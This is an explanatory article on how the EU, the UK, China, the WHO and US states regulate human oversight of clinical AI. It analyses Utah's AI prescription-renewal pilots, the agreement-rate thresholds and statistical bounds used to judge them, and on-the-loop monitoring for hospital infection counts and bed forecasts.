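Suppose that software ranks patients for a heart failure clinic with few places, and a doctor signs every recommendation without looking at the patient's record. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The doctor doesn't meet that standard, so a patient could argue that the decision was solely automated. If an outside company calculated the ranking and sent it to the hospital, the patient could also rely on SCHUFA and argue that the ranking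 itself was the decision.

It is unclear how far SCHUFA applies to medicine, because the case concerned loans and a score that one company passed to another. A hospital that runs the software itself may not fit that pattern. If it doesn't, the patient's better argument would be that the doctor's review was a formality. A high rate of agreement between the doctor and the software wouldn't prove this, so the patient would need other evidence, such as records of what the doctor thought before seeing the recommendation.

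Even if the patient won, Article 22 wouldn't necessarily stop the hospital from using the software. The hospital could ask for explicit consent and offer a real human review to anyone who wanted one. But consent must be freely given, so the hospital would struggle to rely on it if patients who refused had no other way to get a place.

The AI Act might do less about the same doctor, because it depends less than Article 22 of the GDPR on what the doctor does. The maker can comply by providing a usable override button, and the hospital by assigning a trained doctor with the authority and support to press it. If the doctor never uses the button, both may still have done most of what Articles 14 and 26 require.

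### The United Kingdom considers "L-plates"

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and contain no equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The expectation that a professional makes the final decision comes from NHS guidance instead.

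UK data protection law is now more explicit than the GDPR about token reviews. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The act relaxed the limits on many automated decisions but kept strict limits on decisions that use health data, so a doctor who approves every AI recommendation without meaningful review would pose much the same legal problem in the UK as in the EU.

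The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the 73% figure is a poor guide to wider opinion. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission as explaining that existing approaches mostly suit products that change little and are easier to assess at one point in time.

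The commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes four main ones:

- The MHRA should authorize new AI models in stages, as with the "L-plates" that learner drivers in Britain display. A model would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorization by performing safely.
- AI devices should undergo continuous monitoring throughout their working lives.
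- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

Staged authorization resembles an approach the FDA is considering, which would allow earlier access in exchange for closer monitoring. But if supervisors miss a model's errors, the model will look safer than it is. Before loosening supervision, the MHRA would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the supervisors, such as patients' later outcomes.

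The commission also drew on workshops with 78 members of the public. Accuracy was their top priority, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The two can conflict because clinicians working with AI are sometimes less accurate than the AI alone. The press release doesn't state which should take priority. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the charity that ran the research, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

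None of this is binding yet. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate response from across government.

### China's ban on AI prescriptions

China's health authorities issued national rules for online care on a trial basis in 2022. The rules bar AI from replacing a doctor and from generating prescriptions automatically. Beijing's health commission also included similar wording in 41 draft rules for online care in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported. In February 2025, Hunan province prohibited online providers from generating prescriptions with AI or any other automated method, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). Hunan also required them to connect to a provincial center for electronic prescriptions, which should make it easier to see what they prescribe.

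The Hunan ban came as Chinese healthcare providers were rushing to use generative AI to diagnose patients, read images and suggest treatments. These uses can continue if a doctor makes the decision. It is less clear whether software may fill in a prescription for the doctor to check and sign. If "generating" includes drafting, the ban rules out even human-in-the-loop prescribing in online care. If the ban covers only prescriptions that no doctor has reviewed, doctors could defeat its purpose by signing every draft without reading it.

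An expert quoted in *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health*, an article in the state-run Global Times, defends the ban by arguing that patients without medical training can't describe their illnesses accurately, so AI is likely to misjudge them. This is a weakness of AI that relies on what patients type. But a doctor in an online clinic often works from the same description, and both the doctor and the software can ask further questions. The argument therefore supports physical examinations at least as much as it supports human prescribers.

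The most recent change came in May 2026, when China's medicines regulator issued guidelines on selling prescription drugs online. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reports that they tighten oversight of real-name checks, pharmacists' accountability and minors' access to drugs. These measures address a risk that remains even when AI prescribing is banned, because a pharmacy that sells drugs without checking the prescription can harm patients whether a person or an AI wrote it.

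### The World Health Organization's advice

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), non-binding guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), advises that humans should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. It allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk, as long as it is meaningful. It also proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during development and use, and people supervise it at chosen points. A hospital could follow this advice without having a clinician approve every output.

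### What is compulsory, and where

| Body | Compulsory now | Planned or proposed | Must a clinician approve every output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Device assessment by risk class, and limits on solely automated decisions | Effective human oversight of AI in medical devices from August 2028 | No |
| United Kingdom | Device rules from 2002, and limits on solely automated decisions | Staged authorization and continuous monitoring | Not under device law, though NHS guidance expects a professional to make the final decision |
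| China | A doctor must issue prescriptions in online care | Not applicable | For online prescriptions, at least |
| WHO | Nothing | Not applicable | No |

The woman who needs a repeat of her blood pressure tablets would have trouble getting them from an AI system in any of these places. China's ban on automatic prescriptions would stop an online service from renewing them. The AI Act contains no such ban, but a company that met all of its oversight duties would still need a human prescriber, because EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional. UK law similarly requires an authorized practitioner, such as a doctor or a qualified nurse or pharmacist.

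## How have US states and medical boards drawn the line?

US states license doctors, nurses and pharmacists and decide which tasks only a licensed person may do, while the FDA regulates the products they use. A company whose software renews prescriptions may therefore need permission from both the state and the FDA. Several states have passed laws that reserve particular medical decisions for licensed people. Utah, by contrast, has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules for a few companies, so a patient there who needs more blood pressure tablets could ask an AI for them.

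### Decisions that need a licensed person

Health insurers often pay for a treatment only if it is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software to help judge this, but only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

California is less strict about messages to patients. Assembly Bill 3030 lets clinics use generative AI to write to patients about their health, as long as each message discloses the AI and explains how to reach a human. A clinic can leave out this notice if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. This exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, but not necessarily to do so carefully.

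Illinois went further in August 2025 with what the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first explicit bans on AI in therapeutic decision-making. The ban would probably apply to an AI therapist such as Limbic's voice agent even if the FDA authorized the agent as a device.

| State | What the law reserves for a licensed person | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Help an insurer's reviewers |
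| Illinois | Providing therapy and making therapeutic decisions | Handle administrative work, and draft treatment plans for a professional to approve |
| Texas, from September 2025 | Reviewing the records that a practitioner creates with AI | Suggest diagnoses and treatments, if the practitioner tells patients about the AI |
| Nebraska, from January 2026 | Some part in any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary | Contribute to the decision, but not be its only basis |
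| Arizona, from July 2026 | Reviewing each such denial individually, with independent medical judgment | Make recommendations to the reviewer |

Since January 2026, California has also barred AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare license.

A doctor who signed a stack of denials without reading them might satisfy Nebraska's rule, because the software would not be the only basis for the decision. The same doctor would break Arizona's rule, although a patient might struggle to prove it. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review.

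Large insurers have voluntarily made a similar promise. According to NAIRO, a trade association for organizations that review insurers' decisions, companies that cover nearly eight in ten Americans pledged in June 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. NAIRO's members sell human review, so they benefit from such commitments.

The insurance laws focus on denials because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Under these laws, software may approve requests but a human must handle refusals. Utah's prescription pilots are working toward the same rule, which is riskier for prescriptions because a wrong approval can also harm the patient.

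### Medical boards hold the doctor responsible

State medical boards license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, issued guidance on AI in April 2024. Under the guidance, physicians are responsible for how they use AI and accountable for any resulting harm. A physician may follow or reject the software's advice, but should be able to explain why. The guidance isn't binding, because each board applies its own state's law.

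This position works well for advisory software, where a doctor considers a recommendation about a patient. It is harder to apply when no doctor has considered the patient. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first prescription pilot, cited the federation's guidance in its proposal to the state only for its call for regulators, doctors and companies to work together.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

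Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with the agency that regulates a profession to relax particular rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The prescription renewal service launched in January 2026.

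Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing won't treat the software's renewals as unlicensed medical practice. If the software follows an agreed procedure, the division also treats it as meeting several telehealth rules, such as the duty to document a patient's history. The division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the physician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

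That last promise weakens one of the safeguards the state advertises. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". A pharmacist therefore has someone to call, but the name doesn't mean that the physician considered the case, and the division has agreed not to punish a physician who didn't.

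Patients harmed by the software can still sue, because the agreement waives none of their legal remedies. Doctronic's terms of service nevertheless claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) proposed deleting that clause.

### How a renewal works

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The software checks that the name matches, then searches Surescripts, a network of pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise, the chatbot asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists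 can ask for a physician at any point.

The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances (such as opioids), injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Doctronic's list includes drugs that the last exclusion might seem to cover. According to the same memorandum, kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and thyroid tests are among the results that a health record could supply. Both metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, are on the list. So are apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

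Surescripts can show that a patient collected their tablets, but not that a blood test last month showed their kidneys were failing. The office therefore considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full health record or provide a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It decided this would exclude too many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these options and record their reasons if they decline both.

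The office argued that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. In many clinics, a doctor works through a queue of requests from colleagues' patients. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of a drug that isn't a controlled substance, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Existing practice is the right kind of comparison, because many patients would otherwise get a hurried renewal or none. But the office acknowledged that a pharmacist usually meets the patient in person, and that a patient's history is most informative in long-term illness.

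The memorandum also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the software would ask about unusual bruising, signs of a brain bleed, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, which treats headaches, from the list.

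### From approval to sampling

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | When a physician reviews them | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterward, for every renewal | Human-on-the-loop |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterward, for 5–10% of renewals each month | Human-on-the-loop, through an audit sample |

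The agreement requires a review of every renewal in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a 10% sample.

This order makes sense because physicians can stop a bad renewal while the software is least familiar, and the state collects evidence before it loosens their control. A review in phase 2 may still help the patient if it happens before they have taken many of the tablets. In phase 3, physicians will never review at least nine in ten of the renewals that the software doesn't escalate, so for those patients the arrangement is close to out-of-the-loop.

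The state later changed how Doctronic leaves phase 1. Each group of drugs now advances separately, once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have helped the software qualify to renew blood thinners. The new rule prevents that, but it counts prescriptions instead of patients, and ten renewals for one person give the state less evidence than renewals for ten different people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

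The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum rate. The office therefore has to judge whether the results are good enough, and there is no published threshold it can be held to.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a new assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

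The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in phase 1, so a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were already receiving unreviewed prescriptions, but it doesn't adequately address the board's underlying objection, because the later phases would remove the safeguard the officials cited. If a refill always needs a physician's judgment, a successful first phase would show only that physicians had supplied that judgment.

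Other critics also disputed that renewals are routine. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that a renewal can require judging whether laboratory work is overdue or a patient's condition has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that even an accurate renewal could cause a patient to miss a checkup at which a doctor would have found another problem, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in.

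The article also noted that there was little evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which the software's top diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of visits and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2%. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and the study tested the software on diagnosing new complaints, not on renewing old prescriptions.

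In response to the dispute, the board set up a working group that meets with the office about new proposals, and the state started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results.

### Why reports give both 91% and 97%

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Some reports put physicians' agreement with the recommended renewals at 91% and others at 97%; both figures are correct, but they count different things.

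The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
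|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is the more favorable one because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If the two physicians were interchangeable and both had reviewed every renewal, each would have objected to 9%, including 3% that both objected to. That would leave about 85% approved by both.

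The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, defends the lower figure by pointing out that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, so some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences in judgment. However, equal rates of disagreement don't mean equal risks, because two physicians might differ over whether a cholesterol test can wait, while the software might overlook a dangerous interaction.

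Doctronic therefore also rated each disagreement by how much harm it could have caused. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

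The software seems cautious, since physicians thought almost a third of its escalations were unnecessary. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time, but the results above would no longer describe the system patients were using. The state would need to watch the newly approved cases closely, because they are the kind the software previously escalated as doubtful.

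### Is 98% agreement in 250 cases enough?

Utah set numerical thresholds for its second prescription pilot, in which Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. The software can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics, according to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce. It must pass the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

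A physician must approve each of Legion's first 250 renewals before release, and the software's agreement rate with physicians must exceed 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after release, and the rate must exceed 99% before Legion can move to monthly samples. Doctronic's early agreement rate would have failed the first test whether the state counted it as 91% or 97%. It also matters whether a second physician's opinion can turn a disagreement into an agreement.

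To exceed 98% agreement with physicians in 250 cases, Legion can have at most four disagreements, a rate of 1.6%. But 250 cases are only a sample, and the long-run rate could be higher. If physicians disagreed with 3.6% of its decisions in the long run, or about nine in every 250, there would still be about a 5% chance of four or fewer disagreements in the sample. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so statisticians call 3.6% the one-sided 95% upper bound. For nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, the most that Legion's second test allows, the upper bound is about 1.6%.

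A result at the limit of the first test is therefore compatible with a true disagreement rate almost twice the 2% that the threshold seems to guarantee. The chance of passing each test depends on the true rate:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing with 250 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Practically none |

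The test of 1,000 cases is much better at identifying software that falls short, but physicians carry it out after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy. If physicians would question 2% of the software's decisions, it has a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where about 20 patients would receive a renewal or refusal that a physician would have questioned. The state could reduce this risk by requiring physicians to review more cases before prescriptions are released, but that would take longer and use more of the physician time the pilot is supposed to save.

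### Agreement doesn't mean the decision was right

An agreement rate measures how often a physician and the software reach the same decision, even if that decision is wrong. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a recent test result that makes their drug unsafe, but the result isn't in the pharmacy record and the patients don't mention it. The software renews all 10 prescriptions and the physician, who sees the same information, approves them, so the agreement rate for these cases is 100% even though all 10 decisions are wrong.

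Physicians may also agree because they defer to the software, as some did with CORA. The reviewers in Utah's early data worked for Doctronic, which needed a high agreement rate to advance. There is no evidence that their employer's interest influenced them, but it is a good reason for the state's independent evaluation.

A physician can also disagree with the software when the software is right. For example, a physician who orders an unnecessary blood test lowers the agreement rate. A 99% threshold could therefore favor software that copies physicians' habits, including bad ones.

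A better test would have independent physicians decide each case from the patient's full record, without seeing the software's decision. A panel could settle the disagreements. Researchers could also check what happened to the patients, since a physician's opinion is only a prediction of the outcome.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Even perfect agreement in 250 cases would give us little information about rare disasters. By the "rule of three," if a harm hasn't occurred in *n* cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*.

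The rule estimates how high the rate of harm could be before a record with no harm became surprising. If each case has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Cases without a severe harm | Upper bound on the true rate | Severe harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
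| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these bounds, and for most drugs on Doctronic's list it surely is. But the 1,250 cases in the first two phases are too few to show that. To establish with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals cause severe harm, Utah would need about 30,000 cases with no severe harm, or about 47,000 if there were one.

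The rule also depends on someone noticing the harm. A patient who has a stroke three months after a bad renewal may never connect the two, and the hospital may not either. Repeat renewals by the same patients weaken the evidence further, because the cases aren't independent.

No state could run a pilot this large before allowing any unreviewed renewals, so Utah has to rely partly on outside knowledge, such as decades of experience with blood pressure tablets, and on limits that prevent the worst mistakes. A ban on renewing opioids, for example, protects patients from the first day, even if the state has no data. After release, Utah can monitor for harms that the early phases were too small to reveal.

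### First prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. They could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI is another renewal service, Expect Fitness designs pelvic floor exercises for women, and Nolla Health may issue first prescriptions for acne.

A first prescription lacks an important safeguard because no clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's software has to diagnose the patient from photographs of their face and their answers to questions. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, there is no earlier diagnosis from a clinician to contradict it.

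Nolla's limits compensate for some of this. The software can prescribe only preapproved creams and similar skin treatments. It must refuse or escalate cases involving severe acne, patients under 18, or patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Most mistakes would therefore cause irritation or delay proper treatment, which is much less dangerous than the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

Accounts of the stages differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes by itself for the next 500, with reviews afterward each day, and later moves to weekly samples. Under the stricter standard in the state's FAQ for pilots of this kind, two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage. The company can advance only after "hundreds of cases"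 with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that oblige the software to refuse or escalate.

The strength of a result of zero missed hard stops depends more on how many patients met a hard stop than on the total number of patients. If only 20 of 300 patients met one, catching all 20 would still be compatible with missing about 14% of such patients in the long run. The company could test this more thoroughly before launch with several hundred made-up patients who each meet a hard stop.

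The state's rules also allow it to reverse course. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, the company must inform regulators within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The latest published status of each pilot is:

| Pilot | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | Still in phase 1 seven months after launch |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | Approved, but the state's summary gives no current phase |
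| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild acne | Launched in September 2026, starting with physician approval |
| August AI | Renew drugs | Not begun by October 8, 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic floor exercises | Not begun by October 8, 2026 |

In July, Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. Its first 12-month term ended in October. According to the state's FAQ, the term does not continue automatically, and the office decides whether to extend it.

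### Where does the FDA stand?

A state can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. Utah's FAQ says the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority over medical products, which leaves open whether the companies need the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised this question about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology and asked whether federal law allows anything other than a licensed human to prescribe the acne drugs.

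Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, they wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They probably don't have it, since Doctronic's agreement requires it to tell patients that they are using generative AI, and the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device by August, according to MedTech Dive.

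The exclusion for clinical decision support covers only software that advises a health professional, so it is unlikely to apply once the software works alone. In phase 1, Doctronic could argue that its software advises the physician who approves each renewal. In phase 3, most renewals would go out without a physician's approval. Moving from approving every renewal to reviewing a sample might therefore change the software's status under federal law, even if the software stayed the same. It is unclear whether the FDA agrees or plans to act.

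### Licensing the software

Other states may soon face the same questions. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect already given a medical license to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

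Utah is considering a version of this idea. Its slides for the medical board list several possible long-term systems. In one, software would work under a physician's supervision. In another, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise the software much as it supervises doctors.

A license would give a state more power over software than it has over any one doctor, since revoking it would stop every copy at once. But that could leave thousands of patients without prescription renewals on the same day, so the state would need clinicians ready to take over. The state would also have to decide how much a company could change the software before needing a new license.

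## When is on-the-loop monitoring acceptable for aggregate tasks?

Aggregate monitoring, such as tracking each ward's infection rate, is the best candidate for on-the-loop oversight. If the program gets a rate wrong, the error reaches only the infection team, whereas an error by Utah's software can reach a patient before any physician sees it once the software renews prescriptions without approval. Clinicians also can't approve infection rates case by case, because one patient's chart can't show whether a rate of 3% is right. Aggregate monitoring should still meet five conditions.

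### Five conditions

The hospital program described earlier, which tracks low blood sugar among patients on insulin, illustrates how a system could break each condition:

| Condition | Why it matters | How the tracker could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The output concerns a group or a system | No patient's safety rests on a single output | It lists the patients most likely to go low tonight |
| No patient's care changes until a person acts | Someone has a chance to notice an error before it does harm | It lowers a ward's standard insulin dose by itself |
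| Later data dilute or correct single errors | One bad record hardly changes the result | A new meter reads too high for everyone, so lows vanish from the data |
| People can detect, decide and correct faster than harm develops | A late correction doesn't help those already hurt | It reports monthly on a protocol that harms patients nightly |
| Someone can stop the system | Staff need a way to carry on without it | Nobody remembers how to do the count by hand |

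To check the fourth condition, the hospital adds up the delays. If the tracker updates weekly, the diabetes team meets within two days and a new protocol takes a day to introduce, a problem could last 10 days. That is fast enough for a rate that rises slowly over a season, but much too slow for a protocol that gives a patient dangerously low blood sugar every night, so nurses would still need to check blood sugar at the bedside. The tracker might still be worth having, but the hospital couldn't rely on it to protect those patients.

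### Counting hospital infections

US hospitals must report certain infections that patients catch during treatment, using standard national definitions. Specialists called infection preventionists search patients' charts for cases, and software increasingly does part of the search. Wu, Langford and Shenoy (2025), in *Chatting new territory*, note that few of these systems are fully automated. One of the systems closest to full automation counts complications in patients on ventilators, because the definition of these complications relies almost entirely on data a computer can easily read. A person still has to check one item, the results of lung tissue tests.

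At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, a rules-based program flags possible urinary infections from catheters, and staff read each flagged patient's chart. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) studied 919 cases that the program flagged between 2021 and 2024. Staff had confirmed 291 reportable infections and rejected the other 628 cases, more than two thirds of the total. The researchers found that adding a language model made the process more efficient. They aimed to give staff more time for prevention, such as teaching and walking the wards, according to Washington University's *Researchers augment infection surveillance tool with AI*.

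A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, did similar work on infections after surgery in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026). It had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 69.4%, and reduced manual screening by 66%. At those rates, in 1,000 operations with 30 infections, the model would flag all 30 infections and about 297 other cases, so staff would read about 327 charts instead of 1,000.

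A human is in the loop for those 327 charts, but nobody reads the 673 that the model clears. A hospital should therefore keep checking a sample of the cleared charts. This is especially important because Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with the worst records on such infections, and a program that undercounts them would make a hospital look safer than it is.

Other results are mixed. Stevenson, McHugh and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance of central line-associated bloodstream infections at a pediatric medical center*, report that the tool had high sensitivity and specificity and that staff liked it. But Alzyood (2026), in *Healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, tested GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 invented cases and found that it relied too much on clinical intuition and handled complicated exclusion rules poorly. This matters because hospitals can compare rates over time only if they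 apply the same rules every month, even when a doctor would judge a case differently. Newer models may do better.

These programs classify patients one at a time, but the task is still aggregate if each result is only used in a count. A mistake about one patient then makes the ward's rate slightly wrong. If a doctor used the same program to treat a patient and the result wrongly showed no infection, the doctor might stop an antibiotic that the patient needed.

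### Outbreaks and beds

An outbreak can spread within days, so hospitals have to respond faster than that. *A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread* (Baker, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) studied 82 community hospitals. Software searched laboratory results for clusters of infections that were unlikely to be due to chance. All the hospitals followed the same protocol once they knew about an outbreak, but only half received the software's alerts.

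Over the whole trial, the alerts did not clearly reduce further cases. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they were associated with a 64% reduction, though the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 87%. The benefit disappeared during the pandemic, possibly because infection teams were too busy to respond. If so, the software met the "detect" part of the fourth condition, but the hospitals couldn't meet the rest.

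Bed forecasts are easier to check, because the actual number of admissions is known within hours. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a program at a London teaching hospital. It estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission, adds the estimates together and allows for patients who haven't arrived yet. Its forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.0 admissions (17%), compared with 6.5 (32%) for a simpler method. On data from the pandemic, the program's error rose to 30%, only slightly better than the simpler method's 33%.

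Adding up uncertain estimates works because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If 60 patients each have a 30% chance of admission, the expected total is 18, and the real number will typically differ from it by 3 or 4. For 600 patients, the expected total is 180 and the typical difference is only about 11. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the program puts every patient's chance 5 percentage points too high, it will overestimate by 3 admissions for 60 patients and by 30 for 600. Staff can use later data to correct this kind of error only if someone compares the forecasts with actual admissions.

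A manager who trusts a bad forecast might call in nurses unnecessarily or postpone someone's operation. That can harm patients, but the manager has to make the decision and can check the emergency department first. The program would no longer be aggregate if it showed each patient's estimate to the doctor deciding whether to admit them.

### How the law treats aggregate software

The Cures Act has a separate exclusion for software that provides administrative support to a health facility. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) lists the purposes it covers, including scheduling, admissions, "information about patient populations" and "population health management". An infection tracker or a bed forecast would probably qualify. But the FDA's discussion of the exclusion does not define population health management, which in ordinary use can mean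 anything from a chart of vaccination rates to a list of patients to call.

According to FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, a laboratory system that stores and displays results is probably not a device, but a function that analyzes data from a medical device to flag an out-of-range result is one. The FDA can bring administrative software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is likely, as it can with clinical decision support.

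European guidance asks whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients. In the flow chart European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?*, answering "no" takes software outside medical device law. Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which the group revised in June 2025, gives examples on both sides:

| Not a medical device | A medical device |
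|---|---|
| Only aggregates population data | Estimates one patient's risk of prostate cancer |
| Stores readings from intensive care | Generates alarms from those readings |
| Sorts and distributes laboratory samples | Judges how urgent a patient's tests are and reorders them automatically |
| Plans staff schedules | Calculates one patient's dose of chemotherapy |

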